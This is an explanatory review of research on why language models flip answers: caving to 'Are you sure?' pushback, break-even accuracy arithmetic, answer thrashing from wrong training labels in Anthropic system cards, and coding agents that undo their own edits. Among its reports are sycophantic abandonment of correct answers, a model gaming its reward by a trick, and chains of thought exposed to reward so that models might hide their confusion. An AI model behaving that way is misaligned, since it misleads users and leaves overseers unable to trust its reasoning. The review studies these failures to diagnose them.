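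Each extra turn gives the model another chance to make a mistake. A model with a 10% risk of switching at each of three turns will switch at some point in 27% of conversations. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 17 models averaged 57% when they saw all the options at once and 41% when the options arrived one by one. GPT-5.2 lost less than one percentage point, Llama-3.1-70B lost 17 points, and Qwen-3-32B fell from 70% to 6%.

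Models were less likely to stick with "none of the above" than with a correct option. GPT-5.2 kept a correct option on 90% of questions, but when that option was removed, it kept rejecting the wrong ones to the end on 70%.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether models switched more often to right answers than to wrong ones. After the model correctly rejected one wrong option, the user proposed either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of the right suggestions and 4% of the wrong ones. Qwen-3-32B accepted 48% of the right ones and 49% of the wrong ones, which the researchers call blind switching. On harder cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 accepted 20% of the wrong suggestions and GPT-4o accepted 53%.

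GPT-5.2 was therefore very steady in this study, although it had abandoned more than half of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked it "Are you sure?". The two studies used different questions and different challenges, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A named alternative gives the model something to compare with its own answer, while "Are you sure?" only hints that something is wrong.

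### One reversal or many?

A model that changes its answer from B to C and stays there has reversed once, but it oscillates only if it goes back to B. Guo and colleagues ended each conversation at the first wrong switch, and Kim and colleagues recorded only the first reversal, so a model that returned to its original diagnosis after the next objection still counted as having abandoned it.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring oscillation. They asked models a multiple-choice question and then repeated the same challenge up to nine times.

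| Study | Challenges per conversation | What the study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | One | Whether the answer changed |
| Saadat and Nemzer | One | Whether a right answer turned wrong, or a wrong one right |
| Lachenmaier and colleagues | One | Whether the model kept, corrected or otherwise changed its answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Four | The first reversal |
| Guo and colleagues | One for each new option | The first wrong switch |
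| He and colleagues | Up to nine | Accuracy after every challenge |

He and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, both now old. On maths questions, repeating "You are wrong" lowered Gemini's accuracy from 41% to 29% at its worst point, and GPT-4.1-nano's from 32% to 19%. Repeating the question to Gemini nine times without a challenge changed its accuracy by less than 3 points, so the challenges caused most of the loss.

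Accuracy also went up and down from turn to turn. He and colleagues suggest the models oscillated between right and wrong answers when unsure, but they didn't count how often a model returned to an answer it had abandoned.

They described the conversations with a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and the chance of changing depends only on which of the two it is now. Let a be the current accuracy, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. After one more challenge,

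new accuracy = a × (1 − k) + (1 − a) × c

The first part is the right answers that survive and the second is the wrong answers that the model corrects. Accuracy stops changing when the losses, a × k, equal the gains, (1 − a) × c. This happens at

long-run accuracy = c/(c + k)

For example, if a model abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones at every challenge, its accuracy approaches 33%, whether it starts at 90% or at 10%. Each challenge multiplies the gap between its accuracy and 33% by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

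If k and c add up to more than 1, that multiplier is negative and accuracy itself alternately rises and falls. In the extreme case, both rates are 1, and the model reverses every answer to a yes-or-no question. If it starts with 80% of its answers right, it has 20% right after the first challenge, 80% after the second, and alternates indefinitely.

He et al. estimated the two rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. With the challenge "Think again", the predictions for the tenth turn were off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. When the challenge is repeatedly "You are wrong", the formula predicts a long-run accuracy of 21.8% for GPT-4.1-nano, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

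The formula's long-run predictions can fall far outside the observed range. When Gemini is challenged with "Are you sure?", the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but accuracy never dropped below 36.4% in the ten turns observed. Even if the formula predicts average accuracy correctly, it may not describe individual answers well, because the same average could come from many questions whose answers switch occasionally or from a few whose answers switch constantly.

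### When does pushback help?

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, reaches the same fraction by asking when a single round of pushback raises accuracy. The change in accuracy is the gain from corrections minus the loss from caving:

change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

A challenge leaves a model's accuracy unchanged on average when its starting accuracy, a, equals c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Lee calls this the break-even accuracy. It is also the long-run accuracy under repeated challenges, because gains and losses cancel at that level. Pushback helps only a model that starts below it. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, "Are you sure?" gave GPT-5.2 a break-even accuracy of 14%. The model started at 66.5%, so its accuracy could fall a long way.

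Lee tested four small open models with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Qwen3-4B initially scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When given room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy therefore rose by 5.7 points, with 14.7 gained and 9.0 lost. Its break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which these gains and losses would cancel out, is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%.

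The table below extrapolates from those figures. Lee challenged each answer only once, so the rows after the first challenge show what would happen if both rates stayed the same.

| Challenge | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (measured) | 9.0% | 14.7% | 71.7% |
| Second | 9.8% | 12.2% | 74.2% |
| Third | 10.1% | 11.2% | 75.2% |
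| Long run | 10.3% | 10.3% | 76.1% |

(The percentages are shares of all questions.)

In the long run, accuracy would stay at 76%, but each challenge would still flip about 21% of the answers between right and wrong. The model would look stable to someone who looked only at accuracy, while a user who asked the same question ten times would see the answer change between right and wrong about twice on average.

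The real figure could well be lower. Qwen3-4B was more likely to abandon a right answer if it had initially given that answer a low probability. The right answers it keeps after the first challenge are therefore probably ones it is less likely than average to abandon, and the rate at which it abandons right answers might fall as the conversation continues.

The break-even rule is also of limited use for predicting how pushback will affect other questions. It is simple arithmetic, so it is always correct on the data that supplied its two rates, but those rates don't transfer well to other question sets. Qwen3-4B's cave rate was 13.6% on MMLU but only 3.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

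### Longer replies change the verdict

Lee also tested the effect of a tighter limit on reply length. Qwen3 models could write up to 96 tokens (about 70 words) in the short version and 1,024 tokens in the long version before Lee read off their final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Cave rate | Correction rate | Starting accuracy | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
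| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 65.8% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 66.0% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 70.2% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 70.5% | 77% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | 85.9% | 86% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 85.9% | 93% | +3.9 |

The short reply limit made pushback look useless or harmful, mainly because it kept models from correcting their answers. The cave rate changed much less, and in one case it rose by 5 points. All three gains with long replies were larger than chance would explain, but with short replies only Qwen3-8B's loss was.

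Long replies did not always improve accuracy. OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6% on the science questions, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and seemed to lose about one percentage point, though this could be chance. On MMLU, the same model opened 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 20% of its right answers, so an opening concession is a poor sign of whether the answer has changed.

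These results raise doubts about tests that allow only brief replies. In their main runs, He and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter, and Kim and colleagues' 300-token cap may have hurt the Claude models. But even when He and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Haiku reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% as they told it "You are wrong" and reworded the question five times.

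When challenged, Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, even though it had space to reply.

Lee then tested whether the models' internal states could help predict which right answers they would abandon when challenged. When one right answer that Qwen3-4B abandoned was paired with one that it kept, the model's initial confidence identified the abandoned answer 80% of the time. Adding information from its internal state before the challenge raised this to 84%.

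To test whether caving and correcting come from one general tendency to change the answer, Lee trained a simple classifier to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the classifier improved on predictions from the model's confidence in all three models tested. With long replies, it gave no improvement. This suggests that models have a general readiness to change their answers when they lack room to reason, and decide more on the merits of each answer when they have it.

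Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Lee steered Qwen3-4B using the average difference between its internal states on right answers it kept and right answers it abandoned. At one layer, this cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed about the same because the model had become less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong.

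Lee also tried steering the model to keep its first answer only when a classifier judged that answer right, and sometimes steered it towards changing the answer otherwise. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee told the system which answers were right, because the classifier made too many mistakes. However, most of the steering tests allowed no reasoning before the final answer, and the other results suggest that caving and correcting are hardest to separate in that condition. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

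### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's tendency to keep its own answer from its response to disagreement. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city.

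The model then got a second message with advice that supposedly came from another language model. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The model then chose again, with its first answer still visible in half of the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice opposed the answer, the rates were 39% and 85%. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although this gave the model no new information about the city.

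This attachment is somewhat like hysteresis, since it takes more to move the model off an answer than to make it choose that answer in the first place. If the model also became attached to each new answer, it would be less likely to switch back. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test this because they gave advice only once.

The model also reacted too strongly to disagreement, compared with a Bayesian who started with the same confidence. When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice shifted it only 1.1 times as much. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had, after a correction for the confidence that seeing the answer added.

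Suppose the model gives its answer an 80% chance of being right, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A Bayesian's confidence drops to

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it keeps its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave the model at about 36%, so it would switch.

The model made its clearest mistake with advisers who were right 50% of the time. On a two-option question, such advice is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. But when the model couldn't see its first answer, it followed opposing advice from these advisers more than half the time, unless its confidence was above about 77%. Pushback is similarly uninformative, which may help explain why a bare "Are you sure?" can change so many answers.

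Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results. A model that was only sycophantic should also overreact to agreement, and seeing its own answer shouldn't make it so much more resistant to changing it. They found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview. The other models whose probabilities they could read also overreacted to opposing advice, except for a small DeepSeek model that didn't follow the advice at all.

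They also checked whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. In a simple task that asked which of two numbers was even, they sometimes replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted wrong answer 75% of the time but its own right answer only 9% of the time, so it was still checking the question.

In another control, the researchers showed the first answer but attributed it to a different language model of similar size. The attachment disappeared, and the model departed from the answer 33% of the time when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be chance.

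## What happens when training rewards contradict a model's own reasoning?

A language model can also switch between two answers when no user has challenged it. Anthropic described such a case in the system card (a report on safety and abilities) that it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. During training, the model sometimes kept working out one answer and writing down another. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had already seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5.

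In the published example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle, and its working leads to −½S = −12, so S is 24. The model first writes 48. It then multiplies −12 by −2 and confirms that S is 24, but immediately gives the final answer as 48 cm². It writes that it keeps putting 48 by accident, then puts 48 again. At one point it suggests that "a demon has possessed me" and proposes to accept 48 and move on, but it goes back to 24 and then to 48 again. Its final solution has correct algebra ending in S = 24, followed by a boxed answer of 48.

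### What a wrong answer key teaches

In this kind of training, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with a stored one, called the label. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did on rewarded attempts. The label for this triangle was wrong, so the model earned a higher reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

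The model can't earn that reward by getting worse at arithmetic in general, because training rewards correct arithmetic on many other problems. It can earn both rewards by calculating correctly elsewhere and storing 48 as the answer for this triangle. This account of how training produces the conflict is an inference. Anthropic says only that the wrong reward "seems to have set up a conflict" between a stored answer and correct reasoning.

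A wrong label for the area of a triangle is a kind of noise, since the true area never changes. But unlike independent errors, this one doesn't average out. The same error recurs every time the problem comes up, so more practice only strengthens the wrong answer.

### Evidence for a stored answer

Two examinations of the model's internals are evidence against a slip with the factor of ½, which could also explain why the model wrote 48, exactly twice 24. In the first, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a concept or an action.) The graph connected the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any working.

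The other method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Given the activity at one token of the problem statement, the oracle described the model as recognizing a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This is weaker evidence than the graph, because the oracle's descriptions are generated text and can be wrong.

Both results come from a single transcript. Changing the numbers so that the area is 30 would be a further test. A stored answer should still pull the model towards 48, while a mistake with the factor of ½ would give 60.

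### Two answers competing for one word

A language model gives every possible next token a score and usually picks at random, with higher scores more likely to win. In a toy version of the triangle problem, only two answers are possible. The stored response adds m to the score of 48, and the working adds r to the score of 24. Then

chance of writing 48 = 1/(1 + e^(r − m))

| Lead of the stored answer, m − r | Chance of writing 48 | Average number of tries to write 24 |
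|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 8 |
| 4 | 98% | 56 |

Whether the arithmetic or the stored response has more influence on the model's output can change from one place in the text to another. Straight after "(−12)(−2) =", the arithmetic strongly favours 24. After "final answer", the stored response may have more influence. This would explain how the model could be right in the middle of its working and wrong at the end.

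It would also explain why the model could point out the mistake but not stop making it. Pointing it out adds text that favours 24, but the stored answer is in the model's parameters, which don't change while it writes. Each mistaken 48 also stays in the context and may make the next one more likely, much as Gemma was more likely to stick with an answer when that answer was visible. Even after writing 24 once, the model has to write it again in the final box, where the stored answer can interfere again. Anthropic's evidence supports the idea that there is a stored answer, but the rest of this mechanism is a guess that fits the transcript.

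### Thrashing without a wrong label

Two months later, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its explanation. The new model also thrashed in other situations, such as over variable names in code, so Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not only wrong labels. For instance, a model that has seen one variable name thousands of times might keep writing it in a program that uses a slightly different name.

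Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 1 in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That is around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 1 in 3,000 for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the output it was aiming for, but it sometimes gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be common in ordinary use, and hadn't seen this kind of distressed behavior when it tried out Opus 4.6 with users.

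Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a safeguard meant to limit the models' help with building advanced AI. Early prototypes altered the model's abilities while it ran and unintentionally caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing. The launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, and Anthropic soon replaced it with one that sends such requests to a less capable model. If the resemblance is more than superficial, interfering with a model's processing can cause thrashing even when training has not stored a wrong answer. That is a reason for caution about remedies that change a model's internal activity, as Lee's steering did.

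### Most reversals have other causes

Later system cards track a broader behavior, in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times in one response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that this never occurred in more than 4% of responses during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's post-training. A rate of 4% is hundreds of times the rate of answer thrashing in Mythos Preview, though the figures come from different models and the 4% is an upper limit rather than an average.

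In one example, Opus 5 changed its mind 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem. It could defend both answers, because the reading that gave 2/5 used more of the information in the question and the one that gave 1/3 made the question well-posed. At one point the model put the odds at about 50–50. This is the near-tie described in the first section, where an agent loses little by picking one option and staying with it, whereas in the triangle problem sticking to an answer helps only if the answer is 24.

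These rates come from what models write in their reasoning, which training can distort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6. If rewards depend on the reasoning, a model can learn to write less about its confusion without being less confused. The error therefore makes the 70% drop harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the rewards punished visible thrashing.

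The decline in repeated reversals during the training of Opus 4.8 is easier to trust because Anthropic reports that nothing in that training penalised the model for expressing uncertainty or frustration. Anthropic therefore believes that both really fell.

### Signs of distress inside the model

The thrashing transcripts contain groans and whole sentences in capitals, so Anthropic looked for matching activity inside the models. It found that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active in Opus 4.6 during thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, roughly 15 times the implied rate of thrashing. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes, and also when the model got stuck on an integral I and its algebra led only to I = I.

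Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. The patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer. They stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. The patterns for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and returned to normal at the same points.

Thrashing is therefore accompanied by consistent internal patterns, which could help developers detect it. Such patterns may also influence what a model does. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, Anthropic sometimes saw the patterns for negative emotions grow stronger before the model tried to earn its reward by a trick.

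None of this establishes that the model felt anything. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.8 card that its measures of emotion also respond to surface wording, so a passage full of angry capitals might activate the pattern for "outraged" regardless of what else was going on. The panic feature was often active without distressed wording, so it can't be responding only to that. But this also makes it a poor sign of distress, because it may track something common to long, difficult reasoning. Even a pattern that affects behavior as anger does in people could do so without the model experiencing anything.

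Anthropic later reported, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that responses with high uncertainty and repeated reversals were three to five times more likely to express distress. This is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the reversals and the expressed distress.

### What is the model's own comment worth?

Anthropic also interviewed Opus 4.6 before its release. One running copy of the model said thrashing might be a genuinely bad experience because it involves "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". It argued that if a system can have bad feelings at all, one would expect them when what it computes conflicts with what something compels it to do.

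The argument depends heavily on that last condition. When a thermostat signals for heat but a jammed valve blocks it, what the thermostat computes also differs from what happens, and few people would think it suffers. Such a mismatch could make a being's experiences unpleasant if it has any, but it doesn't show that it does.

The comment is weak evidence of what the model experienced. Anthropic had given some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card, so the model may have been interpreting Anthropic's account of thrashing rather than reporting its own experience. Training also shapes what models say about themselves. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences to training data, often data about its intended character, and thinks the model probably can't observe its own states reliably. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed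 Mythos Preview, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which it would choose.

When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1, about 90% of the model's responses likewise included a warning that its self-reports were unreliable. These reasons for discounting a model's complaint of distress apply equally to a calm denial of it.

### Fixing the cause

Damping the output would leave the stored answer in place. If the model had to keep the first answer it wrote, it would have answered 48 in the published example. Taking a majority vote over several attempts could reduce accuracy further. If the model ends with 48 in 88% of attempts, as in the third row of the table above, the majority of eleven attempts would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Penalising the outbursts might teach the model to write 48 without them, and its developers would lose a useful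 warning.

If the label is wrong, correcting it stops training from rewarding 48, and further practice with the right label should gradually weaken the stored answer. Memorised sequences such as variable names may have no label to fix, but developers could repeat the same material less often, or vary the names and numbers so that no single sequence always fits. These remedies are inferred from the diagnosis rather than from a trial that compared them.

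Thrashing can also help developers find bad labels. If a model keeps deriving an answer that differs from the label, someone should check the problem, though the model may be wrong. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix poorly framed tasks.

Wrong labels teach models wrong answers, so developers have reason to correct them whether or not models can suffer. Developers who take that possibility seriously have a further reason. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 in three interviews what it would not consent to, and in at least two of them the model named training on tasks known to be broken.

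However, fixing broken or impossible tasks would remove only a small part of the distress that models express. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic estimates that such tasks caused about 1% of it. The rest arose on tasks that were hard to do or whose answers were hard to verify.

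## Why do coding agents undo and redo their own work?

Broken tasks also occur in everyday programming, where two tests may require opposite changes to the same code. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The program around the model, called a harness, adds each action and its result to a transcript and prompts the model for the next action. To fix a bug, the agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads any errors and edits again until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on steps or cost.

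An error message shows only what is broken now. The agent may have added the faulty line earlier to make a different test pass, but the message contains no record of that. An agent that reacts only to the latest message can therefore undo its own earlier fix.

### Two tests and one line of code

Suppose an online shop's code has one line that decides which orders ship free. Two tests each place an order of exactly $50. Test A passes only if shipping is free, and Test B passes only if shipping costs $5.

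| Version of the code | Orders that ship free | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over $50 | Fails | Passes |
| 2 | $50 or more | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | Over $50 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | $50 or more | Passes | Fails |

Every test run shows a single failure, and every edit fixes it, so the agent always seems to be one edit away from finishing. But version 3 is identical to version 1, which a harness could detect by storing a fingerprint of each version. It could also detect that no version passes both tests if it kept all the test results instead of only the latest failures.

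Even with this record, the task may be possible. If test A uses a member's account and test B uses a guest's, a line that also checks for membership will pass both. If the two tests use the same customer, no code can pass both, and someone has to decide which test is wrong. Test B may describe the shop's old policy, for example. The agent can find out whether the tests conflict by reading them side by side, but not by making a fifth edit.

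An instruction can conflict with a test in the same way. Suppose the user says not to change a function's inputs, but a test calls the function with an extra input. The agent adds the input to pass the test, then removes it when it rereads the instruction. A record of test results would show only half of this conflict, because no test checks the instruction.

### How common is thrashing?

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 80 programming tasks in code that had never been on the internet. Each model tried each task five times, for 6,000 runs, and a little over half failed. The researchers labelled 28.2% of the failed runs as thrashing and 27.6% as context loss, meaning that the agent had lost track of what it was doing. Both labels applied to 18.9% of the failed runs, compared with the roughly 8% expected if the two problems were unrelated.

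A failed run was labeled as thrashing if the agent edited one file more than four times, and as context loss if it read one file more than five times. Five edits can be five steps of careful work, so the 28.2% is not a measured rate of oscillation. Some overlap between the two labels is also expected, because agents went straight back to reading after 56% of their edits, so an agent that edits a file often will usually reread it often too. The overlap therefore doesn't show that forgetting causes thrashing.

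Mateega and colleagues also suggest that editing too early often leads to thrashing. They counted an edit as premature if the agent had read fewer than three files beforehand. But premature edits occurred in about 65% of the thrashing runs, barely more than the 63% for all failed runs.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, looked for reversals more directly. They ran two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models on 500 real bug reports, for a total of 4,000 runs. A program turned each run into a graph of actions and searched it for patterns, including "edit reversion", where the agent undoes an edit it had successfully applied. Edit reversion was more common in runs that failed to fix the bug.

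A single reversion can be sensible. For example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file, saw its tests fail and restored the original three steps later. That would be oscillation only if the agent then made the same change again. Capable agents can also work wastefully. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more of the problems than the other models but showed more of the patterns that Liu and colleagues classed as inefficient searching.

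### Fixing bugs that aren't there

An agent can undo and redo its work without any tests. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to fix any bugs they found in 800 programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. They gave the model the current program but no earlier versions or test results. The model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one block of code to fix the most important bug.

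Hidden tests then showed how often a round of fixing broke a correct program (the damage rate) or repaired an incorrect one (the repair rate).

| Model and type of edit | Programs at the start | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one block | Correct | 29% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one block | Incorrect | 26% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | Correct | 17% | 4% |
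| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | Incorrect | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one block | Correct | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | Correct | 10% | 2% |

These are the cave rate and correction rate from the earlier sections, applied to code. With the rates in the first row, the long-run formula predicts that only about 17% of the programs would end up correct. This is a rough estimate, because many runs stop before reaching the long-run level, when the model finds no more bugs.

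Other runs never stop. In one, Gemini changed a length in the code from *l − k + 1* to *l − k* and explained why. In the next round it changed the length back, and explained that too. In these runs the model always picked its most likely next word, so the same program always led to the same edit. Once an earlier version came back, the cycle would repeat forever. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final code worked depended on which round was last.

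Single-block edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has one preferred way of writing a given program. It can produce that version and leave it alone when it rewrites the whole file, but when it edits one block at a time, it keeps finding fault with working code that differs from that version.

They also steered Qwen's internal activity away from a pattern linked to seeing bugs. This ended the cycles and left all the correct programs intact, but the model no longer repaired any incorrect ones. Lee's steering of answers under pushback had a similar drawback.

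The two models are small and had no tests or memory, so the damage rates probably overstate the danger for a full coding agent. An agent that runs good tests has a clear reason to leave a program alone once the tests pass.

### Repeating a failed action

Some agents get stuck without going back and forth. In one run that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent used its whole budget on 183 failed attempts to replace text in the same file and received the same negative feedback each time. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes 847 attempts to use a tool that returned no output. Neither agent received contradictory feedback.

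Both agents needed to try something new, so hysteresis or a dwell time would have made things worse.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines a simple cause of repetition in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were tested on simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact. For each task, Gumaan chose a faulty tool call and measured how likely the model was to write it. Gumaan then measured the probability again after the harness added the call and its error message to the transcript, as if the model had just tried it.

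The error message made all six models more likely to write the call, when it should have made them less likely to. Gumaan calls this change in probability the corrective gain, which is negative when feedback has the wrong effect. It averaged −17.38 nats. Each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so the call became roughly 35 million times as likely.

The effect is smaller than that figure suggests, because any exact string of many tokens starts with a tiny probability. Per token, the increase was about 2.8-fold. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the right one, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. If the models had always chosen the most likely next token, they would have produced the exact failed call on 19% of the tasks, compared with none before the failure. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for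 two of the others.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, and the effect was still 83% as large. Most of the harm therefore came from having the text of the call in the transcript, where the model could copy it. Reporting the failure raised the probability slightly further on the office tasks, perhaps because error messages repeat parts of the call, and lowered it slightly in a second test on repairing Python programs.

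A detailed error message with a hint about the right argument had no measurable effect, and a message that quoted the failed call made repetition about twice as likely. An agent that had failed twice with the same call was about 28 times as likely to repeat it as an agent that had failed once.

In model families with more than one size, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Gumaan didn't test any model close in size to the leading ones, so the results may not explain why Mythos Preview kept trying its silent tool.

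### Is accurate feedback enough?

Real error messages can be vague or incomplete, which makes it hard to tell whether the feedback or the agent is to blame. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using writing tasks that a program can check perfectly. For example, a model might have to write exactly 60 words and include certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported every remaining error, including how many words to add or cut. The model could revise up to eight times.

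The 19 models tested got very different results from this perfect feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the small model Qwen3 1.7B did so in 17.4%. Better first drafts don't explain the gap. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

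Coding agents undo and redo their own work partly because models don't make the edits they are asked to make. Qwen3 32B, for example, could cut more words than requested but add fewer than requested. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between cutting 10 words and adding 20, like a controller with a deadband.

This study also comes closest to measuring true oscillation, though in prose instead of code. In 79 to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. But of all 12,170 failed runs, about 56% ended with the same draft three times in a row, and only about 11% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts.

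### When revision settles down

Repeated revision can also converge. In a July 2026 study, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu and colleagues had models repeatedly refine research paper abstracts. Wang-Lin and colleagues report that the process converged exponentially fast, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel, in which a model revising code for readability stopped making changes after a few rounds.

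Repeated paraphrasing, by contrast, produced the two-step cycle described in the first section. The instructions may explain the difference, because a model asked to improve a text can leave it alone once it has nothing to add, but paraphrasing requires a change every time. The studies also used different kinds of text, so this is a guess.

Convergence only shows that the model has stopped making changes. In more than half of the failures in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the model had settled on a draft that was still wrong, even though it had an exact list of the errors.

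### Changing what the agent sees

If the text of a failed call makes repetition more likely, deleting it is the obvious remedy. Gumaan tried this and several alternatives with one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
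| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses both the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt was by far the worst option. It put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake, and because the model always chose the most likely next token, it repeated the mistake. Some randomness in token selection would weaken this effect. Deletion would also be a bad remedy for oscillation, because it removes the record that would reveal a conflict between two tests.

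Blocking the call reduced repetition more than any other single remedy, but it didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model had made the same faulty call five times. With the block in place, it kept the faulty call and appended pieces of the error message to it.

The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14. Its effect on repetition was small enough to be due to chance, so it may have helped in some other way. With only 24 tasks, these success rates are imprecise.

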